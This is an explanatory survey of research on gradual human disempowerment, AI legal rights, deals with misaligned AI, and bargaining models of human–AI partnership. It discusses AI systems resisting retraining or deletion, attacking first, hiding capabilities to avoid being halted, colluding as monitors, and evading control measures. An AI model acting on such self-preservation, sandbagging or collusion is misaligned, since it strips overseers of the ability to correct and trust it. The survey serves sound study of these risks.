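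Evans and colleagues also propose "institutional alignment". People now align models mainly by correcting them, much as a parent corrects a child, and Evans and colleagues think this cannot scale to billions of agents. They want AI to have institutions similar to courts, which work because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Governments would run AI systems built around values such as fairness and due process to audit the AI used by companies and by other branches of government. Otherwise, they write, a financial regulator would be sending business graduates with Excel spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms.

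Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive improvement. The routes can operate at the same time, and falling computing costs help several of them. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, then within ten years companies could run ten billion AI instances for every one today, more than the number of people on Earth. Even if the cost of a fixed task fell only fourfold a year, work that now takes $1 billion of computing would cost about $1,000 after ten years.

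Having many centres of power could make decisions easier to share. A bad choice by one laboratory or government would not settle the matter for everyone, and people could compare the reports of rival AI systems instead of depending on one. Each centre would also need things from the others, which would give people more chances to bargain or refuse. If AI becomes as cheap as these figures suggest, a union, a court or a town could afford its own AI adviser. But Genewein and colleagues expect that adversarial work such as cyber-defence will still require the best models. Auditing a company's newest system could easily be adversarial too, so a cheap AI auditor might be outmatched.

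Dividing power among many laboratories also makes it harder to halt a project, because a thousand laboratories would have to agree to a decision that one could make alone. Separate AI systems are also not necessarily independent. In Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, a way of cheating spread through the agents' shared library, and in the scenario *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a secret deal against their governments' interests.

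Evans and colleagues say that people will "remain in the loop", but one of their own examples shows that this might give people little control. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy, and the accounting system was in effect more intelligent than the scribe. Similarly, people could fill millions of roles in a city of agents without directing any of it.

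### Why institutions serve people now

A year before *The Digital Gorilla*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies might not be able to keep such checks working. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. As AI takes over the work, the dependence fades and people's deliberate influence weakens too. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

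Companies need workers, so they pay them, and workers spend the money on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would produce for whoever received it instead. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose to those that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, leaving employers even more reliant on AI.

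Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity would be weak evidence that all is well. People might stay rich through shares or state benefits but lose influence over the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

**Culture.** Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to pass them on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, a belief could spread even if it didn't help any human community survive. AI systems could also try out new variants of a belief faster than people learn to resist them.

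A small example already occurred in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The persona did little harm. It spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

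Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate people, share some power with them and avoid orders that the army would refuse. States that live on oil money instead of taxes on their citizens need those citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Relying on taxes from AI companies could have the same effect elsewhere. Automating the police and armed forces would also remove the people who might refuse an order, and better surveillance could help governments break up protests before they began. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

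### Why the three systems may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state can't be counted on to repair the economy, or public opinion to repair the state, because one system's influence over another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

Some repairs also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People have money to spend again, but they depend on the government's payments while it no longer depends on their taxes, which shifts leverage from people to the state. The same pressure to use AI acts on all three systems at once, so people can't count on any of them to stay sound while they repair the others. In the four-actor scheme, the checks held by people, companies and governments could therefore all weaken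 together.

The argument is qualitative and includes no estimate of how fast this would happen. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway found oil and remained a democracy. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own government. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, since states need little of their work and still take their votes seriously, although the officials who run the elections and pay the pensions are people who expect to grow old themselves.

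In an intelligence explosion, AI companies might stop needing human researchers before the rest of society stopped needing workers, soldiers and taxpayers. During that period, people outside the laboratories would still have leverage that the researchers had lost. The length of the period would depend on how quickly automation spread from software to physical work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, fight back and change course. They respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause a sudden upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology itself does. Local opposition to American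 data centres is a modest sign of this.

Jedlička also objects that such accounts show a society sliding into disaster with no real opposition. That is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against resistance. But this answer is weakest for the early years, when people can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Resistance probably has its best chance then, though the danger is also hardest to see. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely a backlash is to succeed, and a violent one could leave people with less control than before.

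### A model of lost independence

Even people determined to resist would need to know how to manage without AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when people would keep that ability.

In the paper's main model, AI variants compete. Some spend part of their resources helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Occasionally, a failure hits all copies of a variant at once, and people decide which variants to restore. If people reliably favour the helpful ones, helpful behaviour can spread even though it leaves fewer resources for copying.

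This incentive disappears if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. In one example, each AI generation has a 2% chance of a shared failure, and helping people reduces a system's normal growth by 10%. Helping then stops benefiting the system once AI's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's ability to restore it, even if people always judge correctly which systems helped. If AI cannot restore itself at all, it can't wipe people out in the model, because a shrinking human population would leave AI less and less able to recover from failures.

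An appendix deals with human independence and rests on these assumptions:

- People either keep the ability to live and work without AI or rely on it. This tendency is inherited.
- Keeping the ability reduces a person's number of offspring by a share *c* in normal times.
- In each human generation, AI fails with probability *p*. When it does, only independent people have children.
- People's power to restrict AI is proportional to the share of them who are independent.

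If *f* is the share who stay independent, the population's long-run growth rate is

p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

This is highest when f = p/c or, if p is larger than c, when everyone is independent. Natural selection therefore favours more independence when AI fails often and less when independence carries a large penalty.

Suppose that independence puts people at a 30% disadvantage, that helping people slows AI systems' growth by 20%, and that a fully independent population could halve the growth of unhelpful systems. Restricting the unhelpful systems works only if more than 40% of people are independent. If AI has a 15% chance of failing in a generation, half of the people stay independent, and helpful AI spreads faster. If the chance is 6%, only a fifth do. They can cut the growth of unhelpful systems by 10%, which is less than the 20% that AI systems lose by helping, so the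 unhelpful systems outgrow the helpful ones. In this example, people lose control because AI becomes more reliable, without anyone deciding to give control up.

Some of these assumptions are extreme. An AI failure is unlikely to leave everyone who relied on AI childless, and human generations of 25 to 30 years are much too slow for an intelligence explosion. The mechanism is more plausible if habits spread by imitation. An office that trains its staff to work without AI pays for the training every month but benefits only in a rare crisis, so its competitors have little reason to copy it. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They suggest that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals would choose, much as airlines make pilots practise for emergencies most will never face.

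In the main model, working out which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally, those who skip the effort do better. A public body could solve this by paying people to evaluate the systems.

Harsher penalties don't always help, however. In another example, evaluators misjudge one system in ten, and some AI systems can spend resources to look helpful or to escape control. Genuinely helpful systems do best when the penalty for unhelpfulness is between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Systems that ignore people do better when the penalty is smaller, and systems that only look helpful do better when it is larger, because evaluators still penalize some genuinely helpful systems by mistake.

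### Checks that could outlast the need for people

If human labor were no longer needed, strikes would lose their force first, because a strike works only if someone needs the strikers' labor. Boycotts would remain effective as long as people had money to spend, but that money might come from the government or companies they were trying to influence.

Votes, court rulings and orders from an oversight body are legally binding regardless of how useful anyone is, but they work only if somebody carries them out. Today, if a court orders a company to shut down a data centre, people have to enforce the order, and most of them have an interest in living under the law. If AI ran the police, the grid and the data centre, the order would work only if those systems obeyed it, so these checks would be only as reliable as the alignment of the AI enforcing them.

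AI auditors would remain effective after people stopped working, because they don't rely on human labour. But people would still need a way to tell whether the auditors were honest. They could compare several auditors from different developers, plant known faults to see which the auditors reported, and keep a staff of human experts who practised without AI. The government would have to pay these experts, since a company would have little reason to employ them.

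Permissions that expire are probably the most promising check, provided that something physical enforces them. If chips or power supplies shut down unless particular people renewed their authorisation, those people could stop the work even if they contributed nothing to it. They would still have to understand what they were renewing, and an AI system could try to persuade or deceive them.

Such a lock could also stop something valuable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more people give up because of a restriction, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and that countries that accept the loss may fall behind those that don't. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. A stopgap could still matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, when a few extra months might decide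 whether people understand the systems they are about to rely on. But citizens would have to demand the locks while governments still needed their work and taxes, because citizens would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

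## Legal rights for AI systems as a basis for cooperation

The four-actor scheme gives AI systems no right to own property or make contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that governments should grant both rights, along with the right to sue. They want to protect people, and they think an AI system that can earn and own things has a reason not to start a conflict with humans. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve anything.

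The proposal covers AI systems that have their own goals, can take people's likely actions into account when planning, and are "moderately powerful". Moderately powerful systems have roughly human-level abilities, though they may be well above or below that level. It is uncertain whether people could control them or whether they could defeat people.

### Why each side does best by striking first

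Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner may retrain or delete it at will. The owner will often want to, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by, for example, 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't pursue its current goals once it is retrained or deleted, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would back the owner, so the system has a reason to disable them too. Threatening it with punishment achieves little, because it already expects to be deleted.

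Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. For people, "attack" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. Each cell lists people's payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

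If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the dilemma. They reflect the assumptions that an attack can win resources but also destroys some, and that attacking is better than being caught defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model therefore shows what happens if relations between people and AI have this structure, but it doesn't show that they have it.

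A right not to be deleted could keep the peace, but only if exploiting the AI yields enough to share. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, and the right splits this so that when people exploit the AI and it obeys, people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting. If the attack were worth only 3,999, no split would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because whatever the right gives the AI comes out of people's share.

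A contract not to attack cannot be enforced, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

### How trade changes the game

Courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and whichever side cheated would have to pay damages. In the model, each honest deal earns each side 3 points. An attack brings 5,000 points but ends the trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it would have from an attack.

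This count treats a deal years from now as being worth as much as one today. Let *d* be the weight that a side gives to the next deal compared with the current one. It is lower if the side is impatient or thinks that trading may soon end. If each deal earns *g* and there is no fixed last deal, trading is worth

g + gd + gd² + … = g / (1 − d)

Trade is worth more than a surprise attack with payoff *W* when d > 1 − g/W. The paper's appendix uses smaller numbers, with 4 points per deal and 10 for a successful surprise attack.

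| Weight on the next deal (d) | Value of continued trade | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | Attack |
| 0.6 | 10 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 20 | Trade |
| 0.9 | 40 | Trade |

In this example, *d* has to be above 0.6. In the main game, with 3 points per deal and 5,000 for an attack, it has to be above 0.9994. Below the threshold, no number of deals is enough. If *d* is 0.999, for example, even endless trade in the main game is worth only 3,000 points. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that is true only above the threshold.

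This condition is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. With daily deals, cooperation survives even if each side values next year's deals about 20% less than this year's. With monthly deals, that discount must be below 1%. But if an AI system trades daily and expects a better successor to take all its customers in three months, its remaining deals are worth at most about 270 points, so trade gives it little reason to cooperate. Many systems might be in that position during an intelligence explosion.

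Only the prospect of future deals deters an attack. In Salib and Goldstein's appendix, three rounds of trade earn 12 points, while an attacker ends up with 10. But they assume that the attacker forfeits its earlier earnings. If it kept the 8 points from the first two rounds, it would finish with 18. They do say that cooperation requires a series of deals with no predetermined end.

Even when trade is worth more, a side that expects an attack should attack first, since a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Peace and war are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still take everything from AI systems without paying. Giving up that power would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate, because they would lose something by doing so.

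Evidence from human conflicts also supports the general idea that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these conflicts could expect to become many times more capable within a year, as AI systems might during an intelligence explosion.

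### What AI systems would decide

With legal rights, AI systems would control their own money and computing power and choose which work to accept. This is a form of sharing in which each side makes the decisions in its own domain. It could also give AI systems a say in one strategic decision, whether to build their successors, because a system free to turn down work could presumably refuse to help or set a price for its help.

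Salib and Goldstein would withhold the rights to self-improve, to reproduce and to broad privacy, each of which they think would make people less safe. They also suggest a legal duty for AI systems not to self-improve without human oversight. People would therefore still formally decide whether self-improvement goes ahead and how fast. AI systems would have no vote on that or on anything else that concerns society as a whole.

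The paper makes no strong prediction about political rights. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often can't vote, yet most governments don't tax away everything they own, because that would end a profitable relationship. But companies can still use money to influence politics. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could stop AI systems from spending money on political influence.

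### Wealth, courts and the most capable systems

An AI system with money could buy chips, weapons and influence, so rights might speed up the takeover they are supposed to prevent. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to weak systems, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones. For the systems in between, their model predicts conflict without rights, so they argue that rights would at worst delay it. Salib and Goldstein concede that the delay would be harmful if a system used it to become unbeatable.

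To prevent that, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems might have to report how they use computing power, and penalties would depend on how much a violation helped a system gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. People could also prepare a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. This would hurt AI far more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips.

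The reply depends on the starting game being accurate. If people could control or align these systems in some other way, granting rights would give away wealth and power for much less benefit. The model also includes only one way of losing control, an attack. It leaves out the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy while honouring every contract.

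Another objection is that courts can't enforce judgments against a party stronger than the state. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and rely on trade remaining worth more than destroying the courts. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that enforcement could also come from many separate AI systems, which would support a legal order because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. That might work, but people would then depend on AI to uphold their own rights.

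*Against Coercion* also proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power they need to exist. This makes it harder to see how people could lawfully switch one off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already weighs rights against each other, and that existing principles would allow an off-switch for AI systems with rights, subject to due process. Because a hearing takes time, an emergency shutdown would probably have to come before it.

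Punishment is difficult too. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that prison might neither punish nor reform an AI system. Salib and Goldstein would use fines and bans on certain kinds of trade, which work only on a system that still wants to trade.

They set aside the most capable systems. If the first candidates for rights could already defeat people easily, they write, "We are dead either way." But they think a system would have to be extremely powerful before it had no use for people, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it valued more.

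Whether legal rights give an AI reason to cooperate depends on which resources it lacks. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark." *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows in a formal model that the gains from trade vanish once AI no longer depends on people. An intelligence explosion could take AI from moderate power to that independence within months, while changes to the law usually take years.

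### Why bargains might fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein asks why two sides might fight even though both would prefer a deal. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute and that each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 40% of the resources to each side, so both would do better with an even split.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both think they have a 70% chance, each expects 56% from fighting, and no division gives both that much. Such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI, because nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and both sides might bluff. Many people may also assume that AI will always obey, and so see no need to bargain.

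The other danger is that one side can't trust the other to keep the deal. Suppose that AI has a 30% chance of winning a fight today but will soon have an 80% chance, and that fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. People can expect 56% of the original total if they fight now. If they wait, they can bargain for at most 36%, because AI could by then expect 64% from fighting. AI might promise to keep today's terms, but nobody could enforce that promise. People therefore have a reason to strike early, and AI has a reason to strike before they do.

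Goldstein names recursive self-improvement as one possible cause of such a shift, and suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI from improving AI. By this reasoning, trade rights would work best in a world that had already slowed or prevented an intelligence explosion.

The same problem affects joint decisions. People and AI might most want to decide together whether AI may improve itself and whether people may switch it off. Any compromise on either question changes who would win the next dispute, so neither side can safely make one. A deal about vaccines and computing time has much less effect on who would win later disputes.

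Goldstein suggests making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or creating a democratic AI state, because democracies rarely fight each other. An AI state could have its own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would recognise a border. We can only guess whether the peace between human democracies would extend to AI. Shared institutions would also need a rule for counting votes. Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems can copy themselves so easily that they could soon outnumber people and, with one vote per copy, win every election. If each side had a veto instead, people could not be outvoted, but somebody would still have to enforce the results against the stronger side.

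### Deals with AI systems

Some researchers want to make deals with individual AI systems without waiting for new laws. According to LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)*, such deals typically assume that the AI can't simply take over, believes people will give it what they promised, expects them to notice if it cheats, and has goals they can satisfy with few resources.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying early misaligned systems to help make later ones safe. The early systems themselves have little chance of taking over, so a modest payment could be the best they can get. They would influence their successors through their work, but would have no authority over what the AI company built.

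The main difficulty is making the offer believable. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme in which an AI would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People would pay it later if they could verify that it had kept its side and would spend the money acceptably. The AI would have to do its part first and trust people it may never deal with again. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term. These need much less trust, but they give the AI less reason to behave well afterwards.

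Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making deals easier by training AI systems to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A system that valued money by its square root would prefer any certain amount above $25 to that bet. A misaligned system with this kind of preference might accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. The training would have to give the system this attitude to risk even though it had failed to give it the right goals.

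An AI also has reason to doubt what people tell it, since developers often test models in invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies publicly announce that they will compensate AI systems harmed by false claims, and save the data needed to work out later what they owe. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what a deal with an AI would look like and whether the idea is worth considering.

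## A bargaining model of when partnership lasts

Legal rights give AI a reason to cooperate only while people have something it wants, and Salib and Goldstein set aside the systems that want nothing from people. Mohseni, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who uses game theory, built a model that includes those systems. Most earlier work on bargaining between people and AI compares peace with war, but Mohseni compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI. In the model, people can end up worse off than they were before AI, even under a deal that both sides prefer to no deal.

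Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both partners do better than they would without each other. Mohseni cites prominent people who expect a lasting mutualism between humans and AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI will stay subservient because people set its goals. Mohseni uses the model to test whether such a relationship could last even if AI didn't care about people.

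In the main model, the two sides divide resources, not decisions. The model still matters for shared control because people who are no longer useful can keep a say in decisions only if they have other leverage or if AI wants them to have a say.

### A deal that leaves people worse off

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side gets if the two fail to agree, whether or not they go to war. Suppose people have 100 units of land, energy and goods before AI arrives. Later, AI systems can outbid them for land and energy, so people who refuse to deal with AI end up with 50. Bargaining guarantees them only that 50, so if AI offers 60, they should accept, even though they would have been better off if AI had never existed.

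The model uses five main quantities:

- Capability, κ (kappa), is how much an AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
- Independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people's help. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- Alignment, α (alpha), is the weight the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1.
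- x_h is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- x̄ is the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going, so that the AI gets the full benefit of people's help.

Before AI, people have all the resources. AI then makes those resources more productive, so people can live equally well on less. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, a share x of the resources gives people a welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, x and s are both 1, so human welfare, written b_H, is about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, the share people need to reach that level, written x_h, is 0.1.

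### Partnership with an AI that doesn't care

An AI with no concern for people (α = 0) gives them resources only to get their help. If it leaves them a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without them, it produces κθ. It therefore gains from the deal only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain only if x is above x_h. Both can be better off only if

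θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With x_h = 0.1 and x̄ = 0.05, the shares that benefit both sides are as follows.

| Independence (θ) | Share for people that benefits both sides |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 10% and 50% |
| 0.8 | Between 10% and 20% |
| 0.85 | Between 10% and 15% |
| 0.9 or more | None |

At θ = 0.9, people's help adds only a tenth of the AI's possible output, while people need more than a tenth of the resources to be better off than before. The condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because capability multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. So a vastly capable AI could still be a good partner if it can't run its own power stations, but a much weaker AI that doesn't need people could not.

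The deal that people and AI reach may not benefit both sides, even when such a deal is possible. The outcome also depends on bargaining power, which in the model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people just enough to keep them working or just enough to stop them refusing, whichever is more. In the example above, if people would lose half of their former welfare in a breakdown, the AI gives them 5% of the resources, which leaves them with about 62% of the welfare they had before AI. This can happen even if the AI can do nothing without them. Similarly, farm workers have often been poorly paid despite being indispensable as a group.

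One of Mohseni's examples follows AI as it grows more capable, more independent and more powerful in bargaining. In it, people fall below their old level while an uncaring AI still depends on them for about two-thirds of its output. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but an uncaring AI agreed to such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

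Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ. If people add 5% to an AI's output, their help is worth at most 5%, however many AI systems compete for it.

### Costs that people can impose

People have a second kind of leverage if they can harm the AI when bargaining fails. Let γ (gamma) be the output they could destroy, as a fraction of what the AI would produce with all the resources and people's full help. A share for people that is above their old level and that the AI prefers to a breakdown then exists if

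max(x̄, x_h) < 1 − θ + γ

For a fully independent AI, the condition is γ > x_h. Suppose people can destroy two units of output. If κ is 10, γ is 0.2, enough to secure the 10% they need. If κ rises to 20, γ falls to 0.1 and is no longer enough, and at κ = 1,000 it is 0.002. Mohseni does not count an arrangement that rests on this threat alone as a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

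A threat to do a fixed amount of damage becomes trivial as AI grows, but the power to switch off a fifth of its computers keeps γ at about 0.2 however capable it becomes. Mohseni assumes that γ falls with capability, which is plausible mainly because a more capable AI would be better at finding and disabling the switch. An off-switch that shuts down a large share of the AI's computers is therefore much more useful than one that shuts down a single data centre, if people can protect it.

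### The alignment that an independent AI needs

Once AI neither needs people nor has anything to fear from them, it leaves them resources only if it cares about them. Giving people the share x_h takes κx_h from the AI's own goal and gives people b_H of welfare. For the AI to prefer this, α must satisfy at least

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

This minimum holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs more alignment, because it weighs its loss against the benefit to people of the last bit it gives, which is smaller than the benefit of the first. The table uses x_h = 0.1 and b_H = 0.632.

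| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

A value such as 0.94 has no meaning by itself, since it depends on the units used for human welfare and the AI's goal. But the requirement approaches 1, or perfect alignment, whatever the units.

This limit depends on an assumption that Mohseni calls insatiable goals. Under this assumption, the value of an extra unit of resources to AI, relative to its value to people, grows without bound as AI becomes more capable. An AI that wants to do as much computation as possible might have such goals, but one that wants to preserve a particular library would not, because at some point more resources would hardly help.

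The usual objection is that supporting people takes only a small share of a rich economy's resources. Mohseni agrees but replies that an AI with no concern for people has no reason to give up even a small share. For an AI with some concern, the objection is much stronger. If resources became more productive for people as fast as AI became more capable, the figures in the table's first row would never rise. An AI with α = 0.75 would then be safe by this measure at any level of capability. Mohseni doubts that productivity would keep pace for long, since people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

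Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives some reason to think AI goals might be satiable. Training may produce an AI that mainly wants high scores from its grader, and a company can hand out high scores almost for free. The company could promise the AI nearly full marks on any task where it isn't caught undermining the company's control, plus a small bonus for good work. The AI would then have less to gain from cheating or rebelling.

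However, Redwood Research doesn't expect this to contain an AI vastly more powerful than people. Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants also leaves any ambitious ones to drive its behavior. If 90% of its motivation were a wish for high scores and 10% a wish for power, giving it the scores would leave the wish for power as its main motive. An AI may also not reveal what it wants. In the post's trials of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though it once reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

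### Promises from a growing power

People might accept a less favourable deal later if they could be sure of its terms now. But as Goldstein argued about war, a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Mohseni adds a choice to the model. After a first period, people can either halt the transition to more capable, independent AI and keep the current deal, or let it continue and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse than the current one, even if a different later deal would have benefited both sides.

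In a numerical example, the AI's capability rises 50-fold between the two periods. Mohseni tries many combinations of how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains.

| Alignment (α) | Combinations in which people halt although both sides could have gained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

Moderate alignment makes these wasteful halts more common. With α = 0.8, the AI leaves people everything in the first period, so they have more to lose. To do as well later, they would need 30% of the resources. The AI could give them that share and still get far more from the other 70% than it had before, but it doesn't care about them enough to do so once they can no longer stop it.

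A binding promise made early would solve the problem, but someone would have to design a mechanism that a much more capable AI couldn't evade later. They would have to do this while people could still halt the transition, because a mechanism agreed later would reflect the AI's greater power. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often keep bargaining while power shifts gradually, and that sudden jumps are more dangerous. Relying on renegotiation would therefore be especially risky during an intelligence explosion. A slower transition would let people make a series of smaller deals and see whether AI kept them.

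People also need to know when to halt. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs can have a reason to hide their abilities, whether or not they are aligned. The decision to halt therefore shouldn't depend on capability alone.

### How less aligned AI can spread

So far, AI has been a single party with fixed values. In another part of the model, many AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x_a to people, while a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect misaligned variants with probability q and take away a fraction σ (sigma) of their resources. Misaligned variants spread if

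σq < x_a

Suppose aligned systems leave people 10% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take half of what each one has, a misaligned system loses 25% on average and falls behind the aligned ones. If monitors catch only one in ten, it loses 5% on average and pulls ahead.

The situation is less stable if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned systems. If q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned, there is a tipping point at which the misaligned share of the population equals

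1 − x_a / (σq₀)

Misaligned variants die out below this share and take over above it. With the first set of numbers, the tipping point is 60%. The tipping point falls to 20% if the best possible detection rate drops from 50% to 25%. It also falls to 20% if that rate stays at 50% but aligned systems leave people twice as much, because generosity gives misaligned rivals a larger advantage. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

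One very well-aligned AI can't make up for others that are less aligned. If several AI systems support people, each prefers that the others provide the support. Any system that has resources but falls short of the required alignment keeps them and grows, while those that support people give theirs away. In this version of the model, people's share eventually falls to x_h or lower.

The speed at which less aligned systems spread also matters. Mohseni simulated a population in which four-fifths of the AI systems had an alignment of at least 0.99 and only 1% had none. As capability rose along a set path, average human welfare fell below its old level three-quarters of the way along when the mix of systems stayed fixed, but less than a third of the way along when less aligned systems could spread quickly.

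This part of the model fits AI systems that own resources better than it fits models inside a laboratory, which spread because a company copies them. A company can retire a misaligned model completely, which is a much heavier penalty than the ones above. But it has to recognise the misalignment first, and if it selects models for performance, it might unintentionally favour the less caring ones. Mohseni also leaves out false accusations, which can make heavy penalties backfire in Lo and Zhao's model.

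### Why leverage needs a chokepoint

AI's dependence on people gives leverage only to those who control something AI can't get elsewhere, or to a group of suppliers who act together. Suppose AI needs electricity and two competing towns can supply it. If one asks for a high price, the other can undercut it, and they keep undercutting each other until the town that makes the sale ends up no better off than it would have been without a deal. In Mohseni's model, this happens however badly AI needs the electricity.

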